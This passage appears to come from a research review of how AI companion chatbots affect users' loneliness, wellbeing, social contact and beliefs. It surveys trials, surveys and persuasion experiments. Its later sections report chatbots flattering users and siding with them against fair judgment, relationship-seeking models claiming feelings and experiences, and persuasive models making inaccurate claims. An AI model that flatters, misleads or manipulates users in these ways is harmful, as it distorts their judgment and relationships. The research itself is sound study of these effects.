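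There are two reasons to doubt this. First, people who saw Replika as human-like did not score differently on the social health questionnaire, so the benefit shows up only when people are asked directly whether the chatbot helped. Second, there was also a correlation of 0.33 among people playing word games, and with groups this small, the gap between 0.52 and 0.33 could easily be chance (p of about 0.16). Word games are unlikely to have improved anyone's friendships by seeming conscious, so some people probably give higher ratings to whatever they are asked about.

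In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 62% of respondents from the word-game group said they had kept playing, while 22% of those from the Replika group said they had kept chatting. This is some evidence that companions are not very habit-forming for the average person. It is weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion, who are the most likely to use one for years.

### A supportive chatbot or a stranger

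Chatbots seem to relieve loneliness for a short time. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and three colleagues found that talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, while watching YouTube or doing nothing didn't help. Participants underestimated how much better the conversation would make them feel. The researchers' best explanation was that people felt heard, which mattered more than how capable the chatbot was.

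If this kind of relief added up, two weeks of daily chats should leave people less lonely in general. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) tested this with 296 students in their first term at university. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The researchers designed Sam to be an ideal friend who listens, validates feelings and checks in.

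Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student, compared with about 2% in both the chatbot and journal groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. However, UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students felt less negative after chatting with the chatbot, Sam, than after journaling.

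Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kind words can't explain the result. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, and students were indeed more likely to return support to a person than to the chatbot.

The result may also reflect how the trial measured loneliness. It used the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which asks people how often they feel that they lack companionship. Participants who had just gained an acquaintance on campus had good reason to answer differently, while those given a chatbot may not have counted it as companionship. De Freitas also objects that the paired students met briefly in person before they started texting. It is unclear, too, whether Sam could remember earlier conversations.

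The trial is good evidence that a chatbot is a poor substitute for a new acquaintance, at least for students surrounded by potential friends, but it isn't evidence that chatbots make people lonelier. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks AI companions might help more isolated people, such as some of the elderly.

PsyPost describes a result more favourable to chatbots, in which a group using Replika was less lonely than a comparison group after one, three and five months. The Replika users followed a plan that included psychological assessments and regular reports of their feelings, so their use resembled a guided programme more than ordinary companion use.

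### How hard the chatbot tries to be a friend

Most trials compare a chatbot with something else. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of the same chatbot, which comes closer to testing whether the chatbot's character matters. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

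The researchers made the versions with a *steering vector*, a pattern of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity while it wrote to strengthen a tendency, or subtracted to weaken it. The tendency was relationship-seeking, which meant joking, expressing emotion, claiming to have had experiences, and showing an interest in the bond with the user. The coldest version was formal and avoided all of this. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal topics or British politics, and whether the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations.

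The table shows the average effects in points on scales from 0 to 100. The first column compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones.

| | Relationship-seeking vs avoiding | Personal vs political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Made the user feel understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| More a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
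| User relies on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| User wants AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

The chatbot's manner had more influence than the topic of conversation on whether people saw it as a friend, but the topic had more influence on whether they relied on it. Someone could therefore come to depend on a fairly impersonal assistant by taking their problems to it every evening.

The most popular version was moderately relationship-seeking rather than the warmest, and people also grew most attached to it. Relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging than the avoiding ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Participants' sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Much of the rise came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access.

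Kirk and colleagues see a risk of dependence when people come to like the chatbot less but want it more. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, but chance alone could produce a similar figure, because they sorted people into four groups by whether liking and wanting rose or fell. The comparison between versions is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, though the p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test.

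A smaller five-week trial that Guingrich and Graziano summarise had more reassuring results. Researchers encouraged 89 people to talk to a chatbot about personal matters every day. The participants became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and they reported enjoying time with other people more as the weeks went on.

Warmth improved people's mood only briefly. Straight after a conversation, users of the relationship-seeking versions felt 2.5 points more positive on average than users of the avoiding versions, but this advantage shrank by roughly 1.5 points over the month. At the end, the two groups had the same average score on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing (difference 0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in loneliness and social connection was 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10).

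Those narrow intervals make it unlikely that a month of short chats with a warmer chatbot does much for the average person's wellbeing. Memory of earlier conversations, one of the features that make a companion persistent, had no detectable effect on wellbeing either. People may not need it to feel known, since the relationship-seeking versions seemed considerably more personalised to their users even without access to earlier chats.

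People who discussed personal topics ended the month slightly worse off emotionally (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. To find out whether personal talk had harmed them, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with another 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once. The personal group was no worse off than these people, and the political group was better off. A month of discussing politics may have helped, or the people who chatted for a month may have differed from those who chatted once to begin with, since the researchers did not randomly assign people to chat once or for a month.

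A month with a relationship-seeking version of the chatbot made people 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious, though most still thought it wasn't. A single conversation had no such effect. The relationship-seeking versions expressed feelings and claimed experiences, so participants' beliefs moved toward what the chatbot implied about itself.

### A chatbot that always agrees

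A companion can also affect how people see their friends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,364 participants. Three groups of Americans discussed personal dilemmas with GPT-4o twelve times over three weeks. One group used a version that affirmed their views, another used a neutral version, and the third used a version that challenged them. A fourth group had no chatbot.

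People who used the affirming chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social contact than people who used the neutral one (5.51 vs 5.70 on a 7-point scale, *d* = 0.20). They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and Ibrahim and colleagues think this comparison made them less satisfied with their friends. Social satisfaction was a planned but exploratory outcome, so the result needs repeating. The researchers also chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, where flattery should matter most.

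The two groups did not differ in emotional wellbeing or in how much time they spent with other people. The second result isn't evidence against the idea that chatbot use replaces time with people, because both groups used a chatbot for about the same amount of time. In other experiments, agreeable models have also shifted people's opinions.

### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also study regular users by taking the chatbot away. In a trial of 625 ChatGPT users, published in November 2026, Zhao and colleagues had one group give up AI assistants for fourteen days and the other for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT histories for messages sent from other devices.

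Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The fourteen-day group also reported more in-person contact (0.18 standard deviations) and slightly more social support. Their time spent socialising didn't rise significantly on average, but the difference between the groups widened over time. They worked about as much as before.

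Participants knew whether they had given up AI, and some may have expected to become more sociable. But participants who were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted would probably have reported feeling happier too, and neither mood nor general wellbeing improved.

Uneven drop-out could also have biased the results. By the end, 26% of the one-day group had left the study, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group, perhaps because the fourteen-day group could earn a bonus of $80 and the one-day group less than $6. If the people who left the one-day group were mostly busy and sociable, those who remained would be lonelier on average than the original group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they reweighted the data to allow for this. About a fifth of those who finished the fourteen days had broken the rules at least once, which would instead make the measured effect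 too small.

Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. People in the fourteen-day group said they were still using AI less, though the usage records some of them shared didn't clearly confirm it. Only 442 people answered this last survey, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.30, so the effect may not have grown.

These participants mainly used ChatGPT for tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations that the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The trial therefore can't show what intimate talk with a companion does, but it does show that a chatbot can make people slightly lonelier even when they don't treat it as a friend. Asking a colleague for ideas or a mother for a recipe is a small social interaction, and people lose it when they ask a chatbot instead. Convergence is unlikely to explain the increase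 in loneliness, since these exchanges gave a user's personality or mood little to converge on.

Giving up a companion could have a larger or smaller effect. It might free up more time and attention for friends, but the user would also lose a source of comfort and might grieve for it. The trial probably excluded the people most attached to AI, because participants had to be willing to give it up for $40 a week.

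In the trial, people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, but those who had used it for more minutes a day did not. This casts some doubt on the idea that the effects depend on heavy daily use. Perhaps people lose the habit of asking others for help over months or years. But participants had chosen when to open an account and how much to use it, so other differences between them could explain the result.

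### Were these chatbots really companions?

Most of these trials gave people a chatbot they hadn't asked for, and it may never have become a companion to them. But a chatbot can become one quickly. By the third weekly session of Hwang and colleagues' study, companion users had begun to see an unfamiliar generic chatbot much as they saw their own companion. How they saw their own companion strongly predicted how they saw the new chatbot.

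That makes three or four weeks look like a reasonable length for a trial, at least with experienced users. But the study had no comparison group, and about a quarter of participants dropped out, probably including some who never came to like the new chatbot. People who don't already have a companion may also respond differently. Guingrich and Graziano describe an older study in which 118 people had seven short conversations over three weeks with Mitsuku, a chatbot that predates today's language models. Participants liked it less over time and didn't consider it a friend at the end.

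Participants also spent little time with the chatbots. The companion users in Sahandi and Banks's survey averaged 5.5 hours a week, while Kirk and colleagues' participants talked for 25 to 50 minutes a week and Guingrich and Graziano required a little over an hour a week. If effects build up with hours of contact, a month in one of these trials might correspond to only about a week of real companion use.

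### Mood, and the missing trait scores

The trials fairly consistently show that a conversation with a friendly chatbot makes people feel somewhat better for a while. They give little reason to think that these effects add up to a lasting change in mood over a few weeks, or that chatbots generally make people depressed. Loneliness changes more readily, but in the trials where it clearly changed, people's contact with one another had changed too. No trial of this length has shown that a user's mood converges on a companion's, partly because no one has given the companion a steady mood and measured whether users drift toward it.

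None of these trials reports whether participants' Big Five traits changed. Guingrich and Graziano gave a ten-question Big Five test on the first day and didn't repeat it. Ibrahim and colleagues measured agreeableness only to see whether agreeable people reacted differently to the chatbot, and found that they didn't.

The closest result to a finding about personality traits also comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, who asked participants to compare themselves with other people before and after the three weeks. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the affirming one didn't make people rate themselves significantly higher relative to the average person (*d* = 0.06), or make them significantly less willing to admit that they might be wrong (*d* = 0.01). There was weak evidence that it made them rate themselves higher relative to people they knew (*d* = 0.11, p = 0.08).

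Guingrich and Graziano measured sociability, which is close to extraversion, on the first and last days of their trial, but their published comparison of the two groups covers other outcomes. Their data are public, so anyone could check whether three weeks of Replika made people more sociable than three weeks of word games did. With 155 participants, though, only a large effect would stand out.

Kirk and colleagues' trial was much better suited to detecting a change in traits. It randomly assigned people to a warm or cold chatbot and had them talk to it for a month. If it had measured traits as precisely as it measured emotional health, it would usually have detected a difference of about 0.07 standard deviations between the two groups. That is about the size of the effects Shan and Zölitz found after a term in a study group.

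## Companion users followed for a year or more

The trials lasted five weeks at most, much less time than many users have had their companions. To cover longer periods, researchers have followed people who chose for themselves whether to use a chatbot. These studies measured loneliness, wellbeing and contact with other people, so they give evidence about users' emotions and whether chatbots displace human contact. They did not measure the Big Five personality traits or the character of anyone's companion, so they give no evidence about whether users become more like their companions.

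### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot?

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. They found some evidence that loneliness leads people to use chatbots and that using chatbots makes people lonelier.

*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study with four surveys, four months apart. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 answered all four. Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months and how emotionally isolated they had felt. Between 26% and 30% reported some social use each time. That could mean asking for advice on a life decision as well as seeking company, so many of them were probably light users.

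Repeated surveys can separate changes within a person from differences between people. Suppose Ben is always lonelier than Anna and always uses a chatbot more. A single survey would link chatbot use with loneliness, even if neither ever changed. A *within-person* analysis compares each person only with their own usual level. It tests whether Anna feels more isolated than usual four months after using a chatbot more than usual. Her shyness can't explain such a link if it is the same in every survey. The reverse analysis tests whether people use a chatbot more than usual after feeling lonelier than usual.

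In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn describes the results as a cycle in which people who become lonelier are more inclined to turn to AI, which may then make them lonelier still.

The evidence for the second step, from chatbot use to loneliness, depends on how the researchers measured loneliness. When Folk and Dunn used a single question about emotional isolation, isolation and chatbot use each predicted the other. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected used chatbots more four months later, but using chatbots more didn't significantly predict feeling less connected. So there is better evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use than that chatbot use leads to loneliness. Dunn attributes the difference to the broader measure capturing a more stable part of people's self-image. That is plausible,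 but a single question is also less reliable. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

Any effect is probably small. Dunn expects the changes to be "relatively subtle". A statistically significant effect can still be small, since a correlation of about 0.06 is significant in a sample of 1,000. Hedrih reports that average social use of chatbots didn't change significantly over the year. If loneliness and chatbot use strongly reinforced each other, both would probably keep rising.

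Something else might have caused both changes. Folk and Dunn asked about moves, break-ups, new relationships and becoming a parent, and these events didn't predict more chatbot use later. Smaller troubles could still matter, and they are hard to rule out because each survey covers four months. Suppose a woman falls out with her closest friend in the last month of one period and starts chatting to a bot every night. Her isolation rating for that period averages one bad month with three good ones, while her next rating covers four lonely months. Her chatbot use would then seem to have come before her isolation, even though the falling-out led to both.

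### Less time with other people

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Americans who already used Character.AI regularly, and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. Half of the original sample had used the app for more than a year before the first survey, so the researchers could have missed any early change.

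The researchers measured intensity of use with seven questions, covering daily time, the number of chatbots people could talk to about private matters, and whether people felt out of touch without chatbots. They also measured use for companionship and willingness to disclose personal information. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later (a standardised coefficient of 0.42). They also used chatbots more for companionship later, after allowing for whether companionship had been their main purpose at the start. People who start using chatbots often for other reasons may therefore come to use them for companionship.

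More intensive users at follow-up had slightly lower wellbeing. Each additional standard deviation of intensity was associated with wellbeing 0.08 standard deviations lower, after controlling for wellbeing and intensity a year earlier. Earlier intensity had no clear direct link with later wellbeing (−0.03, p = 0.51). Its only significant link was indirect, through later use, because people who started as intensive users tended to remain so.

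Zhang and colleagues think that displacement is the main explanation. Intensive users spent less time with other people in person (−0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing (0.14). Multiplying these figures gives the part of the link that runs through human contact:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.024

Once the model included human contact, the remaining link between chatbot use and wellbeing was −0.06 and no longer statistically significant. But by these figures, less time with people explains under a third of the link between intensive use and lower wellbeing. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the remaining link was −0.11 and statistically significant, and human contact explained about a sixth of the total link.

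Even this smaller share depends on the assumption that chatbot use reduces human contact and that less contact lowers wellbeing. But the researchers measured contact only in the second survey, and the calculation uses chatbot use and wellbeing from that same survey. A man who loses his job, for example, might become unhappy, stop seeing people and then talk to a chatbot to fill the evenings. This would produce the same three correlations, so no statistical test on them could show which order is right.

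The model also requires that nothing unmeasured affects more than one of chatbot use, human contact and wellbeing. Depression could affect all three, since it can make people unhappy, keep them at home and lead them to seek comfort from a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues adjusted later wellbeing for earlier wellbeing, which helps account for lasting depression but not for an episode that began during the year. They did not directly adjust for earlier wellbeing when they linked chatbot use to human contact.

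Another check replaced chatbot use at follow-up with simulated figures for use earlier in the year. The link with wellbeing stayed negative but weakened as the simulated date moved back toward the first survey. This pattern would appear if chatbots had effects that came and went quickly, but also if people turned to chatbots when they felt bad.

The trial by Zhao, Wang and colleagues is better evidence that displacement occurs at all, because it randomly assigned people to give up AI for two weeks and their contact with others increased. Measuring Character.AI users' contact with others twice would help, but researchers would also need a comparison group, because people were already talking less before AI companions became popular. According to the Association for Psychological Science, recordings of more than 2,000 people suggest that daily speech fell by an average of 338 words each year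 from 2005 to 2019.

### Confiding in Character.AI

The same researchers had already surveyed 1,131 American Character.AI users once, for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of the 237 people who shared their chat histories, 93% had at least one companion-like conversation.

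People who named companionship as their main purpose for using chatbots had lower wellbeing by about half a standard deviation (−0.48, 95% interval −0.70 to −0.25). The gap was wider among people who used chatbots more intensively and among those who disclosed more to them. People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and were more willing to confide in them. Single people were slightly less likely than those in relationships to name companionship as their main purpose, so being single doesn't explain why people with fewer close ties used chatbots this way.

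People who confide in others usually have better wellbeing, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). The researchers suspect that confiding in chatbots gives less benefit because they can't share anything personal in return and may respond badly to emotional conversations. Another possible explanation is that people with worse problems have more to confide. Someone going through a divorce might tell a chatbot far more than someone having an ordinary week, so a one-time survey would link disclosure with low wellbeing even if the chats were helping.

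Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that a small social network matters either less or more to people who use AI companions for companionship. It should matter less if companions made up for a lack of friends, and more if they made isolation worse. The result is a reason for caution about the claim that companions harm isolated people in particular, though a single survey is a weak test of that claim.

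More intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing in this survey but with lower wellbeing in the one-year follow-up. The intensity score may partly explain the difference, because it includes a question about whether people are proud to tell others that they use chatbots, and happy people may be more likely to say yes.

Dropout is another possible reason for the difference. 63% of participants didn't return for the follow-up, mostly because they were no longer active on the recruitment site. People with higher wellbeing and more intensive use were less likely to return. If happy, intensive users were the most likely to leave, the people who remained would show a more negative link than the original group. The researchers adjusted for both characteristics, but this can't fully correct for reasons for leaving that they didn't measure.

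Dropout also makes the average scores misleading. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among all 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 who returned for the second. Those who returned tended to be less happy from the start, so part of the difference comes from who stayed in the study.

### Distress in Reddit posts

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied Reddit posts rather than questionnaire answers. They identified people who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep", took each person's first post in a Replika forum as the starting date, and collected everything that person had posted in the year before and the year after.

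For comparison, the researchers collected posts from people in forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and Reddit users who hadn't posted about AI assistants. They matched 1,984 Replika users with thousands of people from each group whose activity, vocabulary and signs of distress were similar in the first year.

The researchers used software to classify posts as showing signs of loneliness, depression and so on, then compared how the groups changed. If 2.0% of Replika users' posts seemed lonely in the first year and 2.5% in the second, while the comparison group went from 2.0% to 1.9%, the difference between the two changes would be 0.6 percentage points. The actual differences were as follows, with the last row counting words instead of posts:

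| Extra change among Replika users (percentage points) | Compared with chatbot users | Compared with voice-assistant users | Compared with general Reddit users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Depression | 1.28 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Stress | 0.65 | 1.35 | 2.12 |
| Anxiety | 0.68 | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.54 |
| Interpersonal focus | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

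Signs of distress rose relative to the comparison groups in nearly every case, but so did interpersonal focus, a measure of language about other people and relationships. Yuan and colleagues report that lonely language was 63% to 106% higher than in the comparison groups. Judging from their table, the absolute increase was only four to six lonely posts per thousand.

Most of the difference in loneliness came from declines in the comparison groups. On the researchers' measure of average change, lonely language rose by only 0.03 among Replika users but fell by 0.30 to 0.47 in the other groups. The matching could have produced this decline. For example, the researchers might match a Replika user who is lonely most years with a normally cheerful film fan who is having one lonely year. The next year, the film fan recovers and the Replika user stays the same, so Replika seems to have prevented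 a recovery that was never likely. The difference in suicidal language is harder to explain this way, because suicidal language rose by 0.12 among the Replika users themselves.

The starting date is also a problem because people may have used Replika for months before they posted about it. Something probably prompted them to join a forum when they did. For some it may have been a personal crisis, and for others a change to the product, such as Replika's abrupt removal of erotic roleplay in early 2023, which distressed many users. Either could increase signs of distress after the starting date, even if ordinary use of the companion did not.

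The second year includes posts in Replika forums, which the first year excludes by definition. People in these forums often discuss loneliness and relationships, so their language may have changed because the topic did. Someone who writes "I was so lonely before I met my Replika" might count as lonely, even though the post describes an improvement.

As in the Facebook experiment, what people post may not match what they feel. A user who has learned to talk openly about grief may write more sad posts and feel better for it, while someone who is severely depressed may stop posting. The software was also only about 90% accurate in tests, which isn't enough to identify rare feelings reliably. If 10 posts in 1,000 expressed loneliness, software with 90% accuracy would correctly flag 9 of them and wrongly flag 99 of the others. A small change in how people write could then affect the number of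 flagged posts more than a real change in how many people are lonely.

Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 American users of companion apps. One woman said she had learned from Replika to think before making decisions, but that she no longer saw the need for friends: "I feel like Replika is enough for me." She had tried to put human connection first, but usually ended up in bed chatting to Replika. Another participant said that family and friends complained about the time spent with chatbots.

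These accounts suggest how companions might displace human contact without anyone planning it. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* that constant support from a companion "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships". Similarly, in the trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, users of an affirming chatbot were less satisfied with their social contact after three weeks. But the interviews can't show how common such withdrawal is, because Aledavood's team recruited participants mainly from online communities about companions.

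Results from these long studies also go out of date quickly. Several interviewees found their companion's replies generic or robotic, a problem that newer models may have reduced. A better companion could give more comfort but also compete more with friends. In the one-year follow-up of Character.AI users, the researchers also couldn't tell whether the company had changed its models or its moderation between the two surveys.

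### How a companion might help

Users who are lonelier than other people might have been even lonelier without an AI companion. Folk and Dunn found that people turn to chatbots after becoming lonelier, so the users of even a helpful companion would tend to be lonely.

In the five-month guided Replika programme described by PsyPost, users had less social anxiety and loneliness than the comparison group at each follow-up. They also became more resilient and more confident in social situations. If ordinary companion use had the same effects, it could lead people to see their friends more.

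A companion can also help people prepare to talk to others. Yuan and colleagues interviewed a man who had run out of things to say to a friend. He practiced what he wanted to say with a character who resembled her, and found that this helped him order his thoughts. Dunn and colleagues tested this idea in an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science. They asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. The half who prepared for it with AI were more likely to have the conversation than those who used AI for something unrelated.

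Another interviewee said that talking to a chatbot had made him more confident and helped him to "look at life more positively". Someone who had become more like a cheerful companion would feel this way, but encouragement or having someone to talk to could have the same effect.

Some surveys link companion use with higher wellbeing. In a large study of Japanese adults, cited in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, this link was strongest among lonely people. The Character.AI survey found the reverse for people who mainly sought companionship. Neither result shows what effect the companions had, and culture, choice of app and reasons for use could all contribute to the difference. Zhang and colleagues also review earlier research suggesting that chatbots can help prevent suicide, so the rise in suicidal language on Reddit shouldn't be the only evidence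 considered about suicide risk.

In Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes's survey of 404 regular companion users, the amount of use didn't directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism, the size of people's social networks and problematic use were better predictors. In randomised trials by Guingrich and Graziano and by Fang and colleagues, the chatbot conditions also had no significant effect on loneliness, though the trials could have missed a small one.

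Effects may also differ between users. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, argues that the same system can amplify whatever emotional state a user brings to it. This fits the mixed accounts of long-term users. But how a relationship turned out may change how people remember their earlier mood, so interviews alone can't show that the mood came first.

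## Conversations that change what users believe

A chatbot can change someone's opinion within minutes, much faster than any trait changed in the earlier studies. It can do this by arguing for a position until the user moves toward it, or by agreeing with the user until they are more certain of what they already thought.

### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether evidence can change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories. Many psychologists used to think it had little effect on them. The 2,190 participants, all believers, each described a theory they found convincing, explained why, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their particular reasons with counterevidence.

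Belief fell by about 20% on average, so someone who started at 80 would end at about 64. The effect was still present two months later. The chatbot argued that the theories were false, which puts its position at 0 on the scale, so a single conversation pulled users about 20% of the way toward that position. For spouses' traits, the generous upper limit on this pull was 3% a year.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) then ran two experiments with 2,193 American adults to find out why it worked. They changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Some participants knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and some thought they were in a debate. Others got replies half as long, or a single message written for them instead of a conversation. None of these changes weakened the effect much.

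The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without evidence or arguments. Larger falls in belief were also associated with factual argument, but not with rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. This is a reason to doubt that a companion's warmth would make it especially persuasive, though a long-term user might feel much stronger rapport than someone who has just met a chatbot.

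### Political opinions

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after.

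In an average condition, participants ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group. Those who had disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points. Someone in that group who began at 25 would have closed about 20% of the gap to full agreement, a shift similar to that of the conspiracy believers. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimates were 15.9 points overall and 26.5 among people who had disagreed.

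The researchers also measured how much various changes to the chatbot added to its persuasiveness:

| Change | Extra effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer instead of older version of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

Factual claims seem to explain much of this persuasion. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the changes that made models more persuasive usually also made them produce more claims. Telling a model to use deep canvassing, a technique based on long and respectful listening, worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

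The claims didn't have to be accurate to persuade people. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to focus on information, its share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62%. But the inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people, because telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people, including champion debaters who had researched the issues and could win £1,000. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It also wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A companion that texts a line or two at a time may therefore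 lose much of this advantage, though the limited AI still shifted opinions by nearly 10 points.

### How long the change lasts

One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 experiments still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect. Changes in political opinion therefore seem to fade more than changes in conspiracy beliefs. This may be because people keep hearing the other side of a political argument, while someone who has learned that their main evidence for a conspiracy was wrong has less reason to believe in it again.

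*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that changes in moral judgments were still present after about two weeks. Only 47 participants, with an average age of 23, completed the follow-up, so the study gives little evidence about how quickly such changes fade.

For companion users, the effect of repeated conversations matters more. A second conversation might strengthen the effect of the first, restore it after it has faded, or do nothing because the user has already heard the best arguments. *Talk2AI* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of four models and had them discuss the same topic with it for four weeks. The topics were climate change, anxiety about maths, and health misinformation. The resulting dataset records persuasion after each session, so researchers can use it to see whether the effect grows, levels off or wears out.

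### When the chatbot takes the user's side

Most companions are much more likely to agree with the user than to argue for a policy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether films are getting longer. The AI will probably say yes, but it would probably also say yes if the user asked whether films were getting shorter.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models side with users who ask for personal advice. Across 11 models, the AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's community had judged the writer to be at fault in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

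Cheng and colleagues had 800 American adults recall a real conflict, such as having excluded someone, and discuss it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and another to treat them as the opposite. Afterward, people who had used the agreeing version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a 7-point scale than those who had used the other version. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

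Two further experiments, with 1,605 people, used imagined conflicts and found larger effects. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one. Neither a warm, informal style nor telling people that a human had written the reply made a detectable difference to these judgments.

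The main weakness is that Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot. Participants also rated themselves only after the conversation, so it is unclear how much each chatbot changed their ratings. If people would have scored 4 without a chatbot, a one-point difference could mean that the agreeing version raised them to 5 or that the disapproving one lowered them to 3. If most of the effect came from disapproval, the result would show that criticism makes people reconsider rather than that flattery makes them self-righteous.

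An additional experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues provides some evidence for that reading. Among 1,099 people, a single conversation with an affirming chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one did. But Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. If that is common, comparisons with a neutral chatbot will understate the effect of agreement.

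In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people more extreme and more certain in their political attitudes, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. Agreeable chatbots also made people more likely to think they were better than average on qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

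People's attitudes became more extreme because the chatbot presented facts from only one side. Validation explained why they enjoyed the conversation, but not why their attitudes changed. So a companion that validates a user's anger may strengthen the belief behind it less than one that supplies more reasons to be angry.

### Does certainty build up?

In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot twelve times. Users of an affirming chatbot felt increasingly understood, but their certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the sessions. They were more certain than users of a chatbot that challenged them, and about as certain as users of a neutral one.

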